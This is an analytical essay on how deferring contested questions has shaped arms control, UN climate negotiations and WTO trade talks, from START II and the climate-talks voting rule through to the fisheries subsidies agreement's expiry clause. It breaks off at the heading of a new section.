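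The United States and Russia eventually agreed to ban MIRVs on land-based missiles in the START II treaty of January 1993. The US Senate approved it in 1996, but the Russian parliament waited until 2000 and made its approval depend on the United States keeping the ABM Treaty. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and Russia abandoned START II the next day, before the ban had taken effect. The United States still reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each by 2014, but Russia kept MIRVs on many of its own.

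### Missile defence

Missile defence divided the two countries because it affects how far each can safely cut its missiles. Suppose a country whose rival has no defences can deter an attack as long as 200 of its warheads would survive a first strike. It can then safely cut its force to the size that would leave 200. If the rival could shoot down half of the surviving warheads, 400 would have to survive, so the country couldn't cut as far.

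In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defences, some of them based in space. The Soviet Union responded by insisting on a package deal covering medium-range missiles, long-range missiles and missile defence. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on deep cuts, but the talks broke down over missile defence.

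The Soviet marshal Sergei Akhromeev was still defending the package to American visitors in Moscow in early February 1987, according to National Security Archive's *INF Treaty 1987 2019* (2019). On 28 February Gorbachev offered a separate agreement on medium-range missiles in Europe. An American official had expected the offer because holding up the removal of missiles from Europe over a different dispute made Moscow look bad, according to ADST's *The INF Treaty Part II* (2016). Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles.

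In September 1989, the Soviet Union agreed to complete a treaty on long-range weapons without a new agreement on defence, dropping the remaining link between the two. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze said Moscow could still leave the new treaty if the United States violated the ABM Treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Disagreement Seen on Soviet Concession*. In 1991, the two countries signed START I, which limited each to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules.

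Setting missile defence aside worked better than setting MIRVs aside had in 1972. The biggest difference was that the ABM Treaty already limited the weapon. While the treaty lasted, neither country could deploy a nationwide defence, so the Soviet Union could cut its missiles without much risk. The technology was also much harder to build than Reagan had hoped, so the bargaining chip Gorbachev gave up was probably losing value anyway.

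That protection ended when President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. His administration wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran, and began installing interceptors in Alaska in 2004. Russia objected to these and to later American bases in Romania and Poland. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a manoeuvring glide warhead, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, describing them as a response to American defences. Each side now had programmes that had not existed when the Soviet Union dropped the link, so a new agreement would have to cover much more. Shevardnadze's right to leave START I was of little use, because leaving would also have removed the limits on American missiles.

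The INF Treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned. But the two treaties had already removed thousands of weapons, and it is hard to see how waiting for agreement on the full package would have done better.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads. Moscow had proposed temporarily keeping the main limits. Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"), a 2026 article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

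Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of an informal understanding that the United States and Russia would do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a successor to the treaty. After the six months, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue. In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

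MIRVs are part of this dispute again. *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, blamed the end of New START on American readiness to use what Sputnik translated as "breakaway nuclear capability". He presumably meant putting stored warheads back on missiles that now carry fewer than they could, which Russia can also do.

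On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", in the words of Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They gave no timetable and announced no talks on reducing weapons. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that China has consistently rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two.

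China also has a reason to wait, since its arsenal is growing and it would negotiate from a stronger position in ten years. American officials can reasonably worry that a treaty with Russia alone would limit US forces while China's expanded. But insisting on China's participation has so far left all three countries without limits, so refusing to set a dispute aside has done harm here too. A short renewal of the 1,550-warhead limit might have given the United States time to negotiate with China without a long-term commitment.

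### Fissile material

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to stop countries producing it for weapons. Governments immediately disagreed about whether the treaty should also cover existing stocks. Pakistan, Egypt, Iran and Algeria wanted it to, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995). India and the five officially recognised nuclear powers wanted it to cover only future production.

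The Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon got around this with deliberate ambiguity. The mandate he proposed in March 1995 called for a ban on "production" and did not mention stocks. In the accompanying *Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations* (1995), he recorded an understanding that the mandate "does not preclude any delegation from raising" past production. Some delegations had told him that the wording excluded stocks, and others that it allowed them. He reported that those with strong views had joined the consensus "so we could all move forward".

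They made little progress. The Conference on Disarmament set up a negotiating committee in August 1998, but it met for only a few weeks and the conference did not revive it the following year. In 2005 Pakistan still supported Shannon's mandate, according to UN Geneva (2005), though countries still disagreed about stocks and verification. By 2014 Pakistan had changed its position. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (2014) quotes a statement in which Pakistan's ambassador said it would block negotiations unless the mandate covered stocks explicitly and "without any ambiguity".

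Pakistan's main concern was that a ban on producing fissile material for weapons would preserve India's lead in stocks. Pakistani officials expected that lead to grow because the main nuclear exporters had exempted India from their trade restrictions in 2008, which let India run its power stations on imported uranium and save its own for weapons. Blocking the talks gave Pakistan time to produce more material. Meanwhile, it added three plutonium-producing reactors to the one it had started in 1998, so a ban would have required it to give up more production.

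Shannon's ambiguity did not cause all of this, since the conference was also deadlocked for several years because China and Russia wanted parallel talks on weapons in space. Without the ambiguous wording there would probably have been no mandate in 1995, so it is hard to argue that the wording did much harm. But deliberate ambiguity suits a text that governments can each apply in their own way for years. Negotiators writing a production ban have to decide almost at once which material it covers, and Shannon's mandate did not help them decide.

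## Climate talks: how postponed questions became fixed obstacles

Every country in the UN climate talks has something close to a veto, as in the Conference on Disarmament, but only because governments never agreed on a voting rule. They left that question open at their first annual conference, in Berlin in 1995, where they also decided not to ask developing countries for new commitments. Setting these issues aside let them proceed with negotiating emissions limits, but both choices proved much harder to reverse than to make.

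### The voting rule of 1995

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change required its members to adopt rules of procedure by consensus at their first Conference of the Parties (COP). Officials based a draft on earlier environmental agreements, including the ozone treaties, and most of it was routine except draft rule 42, on voting. UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996) gives two rival versions of that rule in square brackets.

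Under Alternative A, countries would try to reach consensus and, as a last resort, decide by a two-thirds vote. Further bracketed text in this version would require consensus for decisions about money, and either consensus or a three-quarters vote to adopt a new protocol. Alternative B roughly reversed this, requiring consensus on matters of substance and a two-thirds vote on money.

Oil exporters, led by Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, opposed any vote on substance. Germany and a group of small island states had already drafted protocols with binding emission limits, and a majority might have adopted one. *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) describes how American lobbyists with links to the fossil fuel industry helped the oil exporters, passing notes to Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates so openly that the chair of the preparatory talks, Raúl Estrada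 Oyuela, barred anyone without a government badge from the floor.

Donor governments worried instead that developing countries could easily outvote them, so the United States and France insisted on consensus for financial decisions. Negotiators came close to a compromise requiring separate majorities of donors and recipients, but the United States and some EU countries blocked it. The oil exporters then proposed deciding everything, including financial matters, by a three-quarters vote. Developing countries liked this, but donors were never going to accept it.

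| Version of rule 42 | Emissions and other substance | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative A, with its exception for money | Two-thirds vote as a last resort | Consensus |
| Alternative B | Consensus | Two-thirds vote |
| No rule adopted | Consensus | Consensus |

With no agreed voting rule, oil exporters have a veto over emissions and donors have a veto over money. Each group got what it cared about most without conceding anything to the other, so neither has had much reason to reopen the question. Leaving a procedural question unsettled favours some parties over others, because negotiators still need some way to make decisions in the meantime. In the climate talks, the stopgap favours whoever would rather have no decision.

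Suppose 190 countries are considering a proposal and each independently has a 1 percent chance of objecting. Under a consensus rule, the proposal passes only if nobody objects, and the chance of that is 0.99 to the power of 190, or about 15 percent. Under a two-thirds rule, 64 countries would have to vote against the proposal to stop it, which would almost never happen. Real governments tend to object in groups, so consensus is more likely than this calculation suggests. But a government that wants to block a proposal still needs far fewer allies under a consensus rule than under a two-thirds rule.

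Depledge points out that the missing rule did not stop governments from adopting the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 or the Paris Agreement in 2015. One reason is that nobody has defined consensus, so much depends on who chairs the talks. In Cancún in 2010, the COP's president, Patricia Espinosa, overruled Bolivia, saying that consensus "does not mean unanimity". In Paris, Laurent Fabius declared the agreement adopted without acknowledging Nicaragua's request to speak.

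Overruling a country can disrupt later talks, however. After the president of the 2012 COP in Doha ignored Russia's objections, Russia demanded a review of how the talks made decisions, and the argument stopped one of the negotiating bodies from working for an entire session. Presidents also cannot ignore every objection. In 2009, objections from six countries were enough to prevent the formal adoption of the Copenhagen Accord.

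Depledge says governments have abandoned, weakened or postponed countless decisions because of a handful of objections. A voting rule might have produced stronger texts, but it could not have made the outvoted countries ratify them. Governments adopted the Law of the Sea convention by vote, for example, and the United States did not join.

### Two attempts at repair

At the next COP, in Geneva in 1996, the Zimbabwean presidency listed alternatives for rule 42. One would have allowed decisions by a seven-eighths majority, so about 24 of 190 countries could still have blocked a proposal. Countries did not accept even this, and their positions were the same a year later in Kyoto.

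In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico tried to get around the consensus requirement by proposing to write a voting rule into the convention itself, which a three-quarters majority can amend. But an amendment applies only to countries that ratify it, so some countries might have been subject to majority votes while others were not. The proposal did not win enough support in two rounds of consultations, and governments have not discussed it since 2018.

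Oil exporters alone could not have blocked a three-quarters majority, so by 2011 their opposition no longer fully explained the deadlock. Many other governments had probably come to value their veto too. Petri and Karlas (2025), in *Climate Negotiations Under Scrutiny*, cite the argument that consensus makes the talks more legitimate because nobody can ignore a small country. They think a move to majority voting is highly unlikely. The deadlock became entrenched as governments got used to working without a voting rule, even though they built nothing while they waited.

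The question has at least stayed on the agenda. Under draft rule 16, which governments do apply, any item they fail to finish goes automatically to the next COP. This makes them return to the question but doesn't discourage them from postponing it again, and the yearly consultations on rule 42 have become a formality.

### Antalya, November 2026

Supporters of voting tried again at COP31, which opened in Antalya, Turkey, on 9 November 2026. Tuvalu asked for a working group on the voting options, and Monaco supported it. The Arab Group replied that consensus was "the only way forward", according to a conference bulletin quoted in *The COP we need*, by the campaigning blogger Goodfellow (2026). The first draft of the conference's main decision, the Antalya Pact, proposed high-level consultations on how the talks make decisions. But Goodfellow noticed that it also described the process as "consensus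 based", which left little for the consultations to consider.

Panama went further and announced that it would object to any decision that did not open a path to majority voting, under which a single country could no longer block an agreement (Goodfellow, 2026, *The COP We Need #6*).

The pact eventually failed over fossil fuels. In Dubai in 2023, governments had called for "transitioning away from fossil fuels". The final Antalya draft referred to the Dubai decision as a whole but did not repeat those words, and it promoted carbon capture technology. On 22 November, two days after the conference was due to end, at least 32 countries, including the 27 members of the European Union, rejected the pact, according to Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026).

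COP31 was the first COP since 2009 to end without an overall agreement. Governments adopted many separate decisions, including some on support for countries hit by climate disasters, but Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes these as fairly limited or procedural.

Participants disagree about who was to blame. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) says that a Saudi-led coalition that included Russia blocked any mention of fossil fuels. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who ran the negotiations, recalled the Saudis insisting that "these words must be out" (quoted in Goodfellow, *The COP We Need #7*, 2026). But Haitham Al Ghais, head of the oil producers' organisation OPEC, said OPEC members "were not the Parties that walked out", according to BNN Bloomberg's *OPEC blames EU for COP31 collapse* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *‘Antalya pact’ at COP 31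 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, also blame the EU and report that many developing countries were willing to adopt the pact despite its weaknesses.

The dispute over money can't have been what defeated the pact, because the African Group was prepared to support it despite objecting to its funding terms. The group complained that the text promised to triple funding for adaptation to climate change by 2035 without giving a starting figure or a sum. An earlier proposal for at least $120 billion a year had disappeared. Jen Iris Allan, a researcher who watched the final session, thinks the group's complaint got too little attention. In The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026), she describes EU representatives leaving the hall to brief reporters about fossil fuels while developing countries were still speaking about finance.

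Saudi Arabia vetoed a phrase on fossil fuels, and the EU vetoed the text without it. The accounts differ less about these events than about whether governments had already settled the matter in Dubai. People who think they had will blame Saudi Arabia for reopening it, while people who think every new decision needs fresh agreement will blame the EU for insisting on the phrase.

A voting rule might not have helped the EU. The European Parliament account says that more than 130 parties refused to adopt the pact, but The COP Observatory traces this number to a letter in which about 130 countries asked for the outcome to reflect the Dubai commitment. Far fewer objected to the final text. If 197 countries had voted, a two-thirds majority would have taken 132 votes. The signatories would have fallen just short even if they had all voted for such an outcome, and signing a letter commits a government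 to very little. The 32 countries that did object were fewer than half of the 66 needed to block a decision. Under Alternative A, the conference might therefore have adopted the weak pact over the EU's objections.

This assumes the draft would have been the same. If Saudi Arabia had not had a veto, Bowen might have kept the fossil fuel wording, and more countries might have voted for the draft. Still, the countries that preferred no decision in Antalya included some that wanted much stronger action. Under consensus, they could block a text they disliked but could not secure the one they wanted, whereas oil exporters could accept either a weak pact or none.

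Governments also failed to agree on the agenda item about decision-making and carried it forward to the next COP under rule 16, as Chatterjee and Kung record. On 3 December the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, announced changes to how his staff support the talks. The changes do not drop consensus, according to The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026), and Stiell could not have dropped it on his own.

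### The countries left out of the Berlin Mandate

The other question from 1995 was who had to cut emissions. The 1992 convention listed the industrialised countries in an annex and said they should take the lead. In Berlin, governments agreed that the existing commitments were inadequate and launched talks on a stronger treaty. Their instructions for those talks, known as the Berlin Mandate, ruled out new commitments for countries not on the list.

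There were good reasons for this. Industrialised countries had caused most past emissions and were much richer. China, India and others would probably have refused to start negotiating on any other terms. But the mandate included no date for returning to the question, so it came closer to excluding the question than deferring it.

In July 1997, five months before the talks were due to end in Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95–0 against signing any treaty that limited industrialised countries' emissions unless it also set new limits for developing countries in the same period. The senators also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy. Their resolution did not bind the president, but a treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate. American negotiators therefore needed the treaty to include new limits for developing countries, which the Berlin Mandate prohibited.

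The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their combined emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012, but set no limits for developing countries. Negotiators dropped a clause that would have let developing countries accept limits voluntarily, after China, India and others objected. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate. In 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, complaining that it exempted China and India.

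The omission mattered more each year, because emissions grew fastest in the countries without limits. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide around 2006. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, and Japan and Russia refused new targets for the period after 2012. The limits for that period covered only about 15 percent of the world's emissions.

Staying off the list had also become valuable. Countries outside it had no emissions limits and could receive climate finance, and the convention didn't let others add a country without its approval. South Korea joined the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in 1996, and Singapore and Qatar became richer than most of the countries on the list, but none of the three was willing to be added.

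The convention required governments to reassess, by the end of 1998, whether its commitments were adequate. They met that year but could not agree on what to review, because industrialised countries wanted to consider developing countries' emissions too. They have since kept the review on the agenda without discussing it.

The Berlin Mandate exempted developing countries from new limits, which plausibly contributed to the United States staying out of Kyoto, though it was probably not the only reason. Senators explicitly objected to the exemption after the mandate had settled it, but many of them would have opposed an expensive treaty anyway. Modest limits on China and India might not have won the 67 Senate votes needed for ratification, and demanding those limits in 1995 might have prevented any talks at all. The stronger evidence of harm comes from later years, when countries that had grown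 rich or begun to emit far more still had no obligation to accept limits.

Governments began to undo the division in Durban in 2011, when they agreed that the next treaty would apply to everyone. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country has to submit a target for its emissions and update it every five years. But each country writes its own target and has no legal duty to meet it, which allowed President Obama to join without the Senate's approval. Governments settled the dispute after 20 years by giving up on the kind of negotiated, binding limits that the Berlin talks had been meant to produce.

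The old division persists in arguments about money. A second list from 1992 still determines which countries must provide climate finance, and China and the Gulf states are not on it. Rich countries want them to contribute, while developing countries want the original donors to first pay what they promised. Petri and Karlas describe the lack of trust between these groups as a significant obstacle to reforming the talks, so the dispute over who should act also makes the dispute over voting harder to settle.

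### The carbon market rules, finished nine years later

In Paris, governments also postponed the rules for trading emission cuts, but this time they did finish them. Article 6 of the agreement lets one country pay for a cut in another and count it towards its own target. The two countries can trade directly or through a UN-supervised market.

The main danger is double counting. Suppose Switzerland pays for a project that cuts Thailand's emissions by a million tonnes. If both countries subtract the million tonnes from their totals, they will report a combined cut of two million tonnes when emissions fell by only one million. Thailand can prevent this by adding a million tonnes back to its own total when it sells the credit for the cut.

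Governments had planned to finish the rules in Katowice, Poland, in 2018, but failed there and again in Madrid in 2019. Brazil opposed requiring sellers in the UN market to make this adjustment for every credit. It also wanted countries to be able to use credits left over from Kyoto Protocol projects. In Glasgow in November 2021, governments agreed that sellers must make the adjustment whenever they authorise a credit for use towards another country's target. In return, countries could use some of the old credits, from projects registered since 2013. Governments did not finish most of the remaining technical rules until they met in Baku in November 2024.

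The result is decent but has clear weaknesses. The rule against double counting is sound, and 5 percent of the credits issued in the UN market go to help poor countries adapt to climate change. But the old credits mostly pay for cuts already made, so a country that uses them can do less at home without causing any new cut elsewhere. Countries that trade directly set most of the terms themselves and can keep some details confidential. Reviewers can point out inconsistencies but cannot cancel the credits. Some countries didn't wait for the rules. Switzerland and Peru signed a trading agreement in 2020, a year before Glasgow, and Thailand transferred its first credits to Switzerland in early 2024.

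Brazil, the country holding out, wanted a market, and that probably mattered more than any deadline in getting governments to finish this task. A deadline alone cannot explain it, since they missed the first one by three years. Brazil had old credits that were worth little unless the new rules admitted them, and it hoped to sell new ones, so it lost something each time a conference failed. Saudi Arabia loses nothing comparable when governments postpone the question of voting to another year.

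## Trade talks: deadlines, review clauses and expiry dates

Governments that put off a question often promise to return to it by a certain date, as they did with the carbon market rules. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which opened in 1995 and takes nearly all its decisions by consensus, have made many such promises. These are easiest to compare by what happens if governments do nothing.

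| Device | If governments do nothing | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline with no penalty | The existing agreement continues | Those who wanted the postponed issue settled |
| Review clause | The existing agreement continues, perhaps after a meeting | The same governments |
| Expiry of one side's benefit | That side loses the benefit | Those who had it |
| Expiry of the whole agreement | The agreement ends | Everyone who values it |

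The first two devices let a government that likes the existing agreement wait comfortably. The third puts pressure on one side, and the fourth on every government that values the agreement, including those already willing to settle the postponed issue.

### Promises with no penalty

An emergency safeguard lets a government temporarily restrict imports when a sudden increase is hurting its own firms. Countries have long had this right for goods. When they negotiated the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which covers industries such as banking and tourism, they could not agree whether services needed a safeguard too, so they deferred the question and set a firm deadline. Article X of the GATS, reproduced in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, required the results of negotiations on safeguards to take effect within three years, by January 1998.

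Negotiators missed the deadline. In December 2002 Hamid Mamdouh, the head of the WTO's services division, told reporters that they still had to settle whom a safeguard would protect, from what, and why. Raghavan's *Back to square one on GATS emergency safeguards* reports that the talks had returned to whether an agreement was desirable at all. Eight Southeast Asian countries later proposed a detailed mechanism (Our World Is Not for Sale, *ASEAN tables emergency safeguard proposal in GATS talks*). Yazdani (2012) found the question still open after more than fifteen years, and no mechanism exists today.

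Part of the difficulty was technical. If a foreign bank has opened branches and hired local staff, it is hard to say what restricting "imports" of banking would involve. But countries that export services also had little reason to solve the problem, because other governments had already promised to open their markets, and without a safeguard those promises stayed fully binding. Countries that wanted a safeguard could only threaten to offer less next time.

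Article X did include some temporary relief. Until the talks finished, a government could give notice after one year, instead of the usual three, that it wanted to change or withdraw a market-opening promise. For the original promises, this advantage had disappeared by January 1998 because three years had passed. The relief therefore put no pressure on exporters after the deadline, when it might have been most useful.

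The GATS also left two other subjects for later, which allows a rough comparison of deadlines. Governments had to finish the safeguard talks within three years and start talks on government purchasing within two, but they set no date for talks on subsidies. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, reported that discussions on these leftover rules had produced "no concrete results". The stricter deadline for safeguards made no visible difference, though three cases are too few to prove much.

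The 1994 agriculture agreement required governments to start new negotiations on farm trade about five years after it took effect, and they did so on time, in early 2000. A general round of services talks began that January under a similar requirement. Both requirements covered only when talks would begin. In 2001 WTO members folded the two sets of talks into the Doha Round, a broad negotiation that stalled in 2008 and never recovered. They agreed in 2015 to abolish export subsidies for farm products, but most limits on farm tariffs and domestic subsidies are still those of 1994. Agriculture was among the unresolved issues when ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, according to IISD's *Inside MC14*. According to Third World Network, the chair of the services talks reported in 2025 that some members were unsure how to proceed. The US–China trade deal of 2020 likewise left harder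 issues to a second phase, with no penalty for failing to reach one.

The agriculture agreement also contained a "peace clause", which protected many farm subsidies from legal challenge for nine years. Its expiry at the end of 2003 gave one side, the countries with large subsidies, a reason to reach a new agreement before then, but they let it expire. A legal case takes years and usually concerns one product, so the threat may have been too small to outweigh the anger of farmers at home. Brazil had also begun a successful case against American cotton subsidies before the clause ended, which suggests that the protection was weaker than it seemed.

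Foulon (2022), in *Path dependency in issue linkages and institutional choices*, studied South Korea to explain why countries that refused further cuts to farm protection in the Doha Round made them in bilateral trade deals. Bilateral deals were easier because governments could leave out the most sensitive products. South Korea, for example, kept rice out of its agreement with the United States. Such deals lower some protection but leave the most difficult part of the farm dispute unresolved, and governments that have already opened other markets bilaterally have less to gain from a worldwide settlement.

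### Linking farm trade to other issues

By the time of the 1994 agreement, farm trade had been largely outside world trade rules for more than four decades. In the 1940s American farm programmes relied on import quotas and export subsidies, and the drafters of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, allowed both for farm products under certain conditions. By the late 1960s American farming had become competitive, and the United States wanted other countries to open their markets.

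By then the exceptions were helping its rivals. In 1962 Western European governments had created the Common Agricultural Policy, which guaranteed farmers high prices. Farmers responded by producing more than Europeans could eat, and governments subsidised exports to get rid of the surplus. Farmers, agriculture ministries and politicians from rural districts all defended the system. Farm tariffs still averaged more than 40 percent in 1998, compared with 5 to 10 percent for industrial goods. This is a clear case of entrenchment, and it hurt the country that had asked for the exceptions, among others.

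In the Tokyo Round of trade talks (1973–79), the European Community wanted a deal on industrial tariffs but not on farm trade, and it got the two separated. Schoppa, in *Agricultural Trade*, says this essentially guaranteed that Europe would not have to change its farm policy much. Countries could pick among ten agreements at the end of the round.

The Uruguay Round (1986–94) was a package deal. When farm talks failed at a 1990 conference in Brussels, Latin American countries refused to negotiate on anything else. A year later GATT's director-general, Arthur Dunkel, put all the subjects into a single draft. Japan eventually ended its ban on rice imports, and Europe agreed to cut its farm subsidies.

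The political scientist Christina Davis concluded that this kind of linkage made governments more likely to open farm markets. Her 2004 paper, *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, used statistics on American negotiations with Japan and the European Union from 1970 to 1999, together with case studies. Her earlier working paper on the same negotiations, *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (2001), gives the data and the size of the effect.

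The working paper covers 156 negotiations with Japan and 114 with the EU. Davis counted each product separately, so one trade round could contribute many cases. She sorted the outcomes into no change, a minor change such as a larger import quota, and a major change such as replacing a quota with a tariff. She also scored linkage from zero to three. She gave zero to talks about farm products alone, one to loosely connected talks, two to the Tokyo Round, and three to the Uruguay Round and to legal complaints that covered farm and industrial goods together.

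Davis used ordered probit, a statistical model for outcomes that fall into ranked categories, to separate the effect of linkage from other influences such as American threats, government budgets, economic growth and domestic politics. With these held constant, moving from no linkage to the strongest linkage raised the probability of a major change by 70 percentage points (plus or minus 11) in Japan and by 41 points in Europe.

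| Influence on farm talks | Japan | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest linkage, compared with none | +70 points | +41 points |
| Legal ruling against the policy | +66 points | No significant effect |
| Strongest American threat, compared with none | +38 points | No significant effect |

Davis attributes this to linkage bringing other industries into the argument. A Japanese car maker has no particular reason to lobby for rice imports, but it may do so if a deal on industrial goods depends on them. Japanese exporters endorsed Dunkel's draft and urged their government to be more flexible on farming. In the 1998 Asia-Pacific talks on fish, where each government could set its own pace, Japanese business stayed largely silent and Japan conceded nothing.

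The effects are large, but the 270 cases are not fully independent. About 21 of the Japanese cases and 26 of the European ones came from the Uruguay Round, and they make up much of the group with the strongest linkage, so anything else unusual about that round would look like an effect of linkage. Schoppa raises a related problem, that a country's power may secure both the linkage and the concessions. The United States could insist on a package in the 1980s partly because other farm exporters supported it.

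Paarlberg (1997), in *Agricultural Policy Reform and the Uruguay Round*, gives the package much less credit. Europe cut its guaranteed grain prices by 29 percent in reforms agreed in 1991–92, and he argues that the round contributed little to this. He gives more weight to American threats in a separate dispute over a promise about animal feed that Europe had made 30 years earlier. He thinks the round added almost nothing to American reforms, which in 1995–96 owed more to changes in party control of Congress and in grain markets. Meanwhile, agreements on everything else had to wait until the United States and Europe settled their farm dispute in 1992–93.

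Paarlberg and Davis disagree most about Europe. The European reforms came soon after the Brussels failure had made the linkage credible, but also during the separate dispute over feed, so the timing doesn't settle the matter. The evidence for Japan is stronger, since the same government made concessions when the talks were linked and refused when they were not.

The Doha Round, which began after Davis's data end, shows that linkage works only if the package includes something the reluctant side still wants. It too was a package deal covering farming, industry and services, but it failed. Industrial tariffs in rich countries were already low by then, so American and European exporters wanted better access to markets such as China, India and Brazil. When those countries offered less than the exporters had hoped for, business had little reason to fight farmers at home.

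### Why trade facilitation survived

In Singapore in 1996, WTO ministers agreed to study four new subjects: investment, competition policy, openness in government purchasing, and trade facilitation, which means making it quicker and cheaper to get goods through customs. The European Union pushed hardest to negotiate on all four, partly to balance the concessions it expected to make on farming. Many developing countries objected, and the dispute helped break up a ministerial conference in Cancún in 2003. The following year, members dropped the first three subjects from the Doha round of talks and began negotiating on trade facilitation. They concluded the Trade Facilitation Agreement in December 2013, and it took effect in 2017.

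Customs reform was easier to agree on because a country usually gains from its own reforms. If a Kenyan factory waits two weeks for parts because of paperwork at the port, Kenya is worse off whatever other countries do. Investment rules, by contrast, might stop a government from favouring local firms, which many developing countries wanted to keep doing. The main objection to customs reform was the expense of computers, training and new procedures. Negotiators answered it by letting each developing country decide which obligations it would meet at once, which later, and which only after receiving help.

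Separating customs from investment stopped the other three subjects from holding up customs reform, but it did not make the reform attractive. The case is therefore weak evidence that separating issues helps with hard disputes. It is better evidence that a package can delay agreement on an easy issue, much as in Heifetz and Ponsati's account of bargaining under uncertainty.

Even then, members had not fully separated the issues. In July 2014 India refused to let them formally adopt the customs agreement until they gave it more assurance about its public food stocks, which risked breaking the limits on farm subsidies. Members had already agreed not to bring legal cases against such programmes while they looked for a permanent solution. In November they made clear that this protection would last until they found one. They also missed their 2017 target for finding it.

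The customs agreement has a review clause, which members have used without much trouble. They aim to finish a second review by the end of 2026, although they are still discussing technical help and support for later reforms, according to EconoTimes' *WTO members seek year-end agreement on trade facilitation review* (2026). This task is easier than most considered here because members have already settled the main question of what the agreement should require and are only checking how well it works.

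Interest in the other three subjects continued after they were dropped. A large group of countries later negotiated a narrower agreement on simplifying investment procedures and asked to add it to the WTO's rules. Ministers considered the request in Yaoundé, but opponents blocked it.

### A fisheries treaty with an expiry date

In June 2022 WTO members agreed to ban subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing overexploited stocks without measures to rebuild them, and for fishing in parts of the high seas that no regional body manages. They left out broader subsidies, such as aid for new vessels and fuel, that help build too many boats or make them too cheap to operate. These may do more damage in the long run, because a larger fleet puts pressure on every stock it can reach.

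The fisheries agreement took effect on 15 September 2025. It will end after four years, in September 2029, unless members have adopted fuller rules by then or the General Council, the WTO's main decision-making body between ministerial conferences, decides otherwise.

The effect of this expiry clause depends on what each government would do without it. Suppose three kinds of government value the possible outcomes as follows, where having no rules is worth zero.

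| Government | Fuller rules | Current rules | No rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants stronger limits | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Prefers the current limits | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Would welcome expiry | −3 | −1 | 0 |

An expiry clause is meant to influence the second government. Without one, that government would reject fuller rules because it can keep the two points it gets from the current ones. If the current rules are certain to end, it must choose between one point from the fuller rules and nothing, so it accepts the fuller rules.

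But if the second government thinks an extension is more likely than not, holding out is worth more than one point on average, and it will reject the fuller rules again. Governments that want stronger limits make an extension more likely, because they also value the current rules and would be among the first to ask for more time.

WTO rules allow a vote when consensus fails, but members almost never hold one, so one determined government can usually block both fuller rules and an extension of the current ones. In the example, an expiry clause lets the third government end the current rules for everybody by blocking both and waiting. To prevent that, the others would have to weaken the fuller rules or offer it something on another issue.

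This makes the threat of expiry hard to use. The threat is weak if everyone wants to keep the current rules, because they will probably extend them. If some government wants the rules to end, the threat is believable, but that government can also veto the fuller rules it was supposed to produce. An expiry clause works best when everyone would accept fuller rules to avoid losing the current ones, and nobody expects an extension.

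Governments that would welcome expiry are hard to identify, because they have no reason to say so and can simply keep objecting to drafts. A government that has not accepted the agreement may also care little whether it survives, yet can still take part in General Council decisions.

The negotiators have made little progress. India's objections helped prevent agreement on a draft of the fuller rules in 2024. India has argued that rich countries with large industrial fleets should make deeper cuts, and has sought a 25-year exemption for developing countries. In Yaoundé, ministers agreed only to keep negotiating and to aim for recommendations at their next conference, according to India Shipping News' *The 14th Ministerial Conference of the WTO concluded on March 30, 2026* (2026). If they keep to their usual interval of about two years, they will meet in 2028, with about a year left. Paraguay,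 Samoa, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines also accepted the existing agreement in Yaoundé, Third World Network reports. Each new member gives another government a formal stake in the current rules, but that may only make an extension more likely.

### The tariff ban that lapsed

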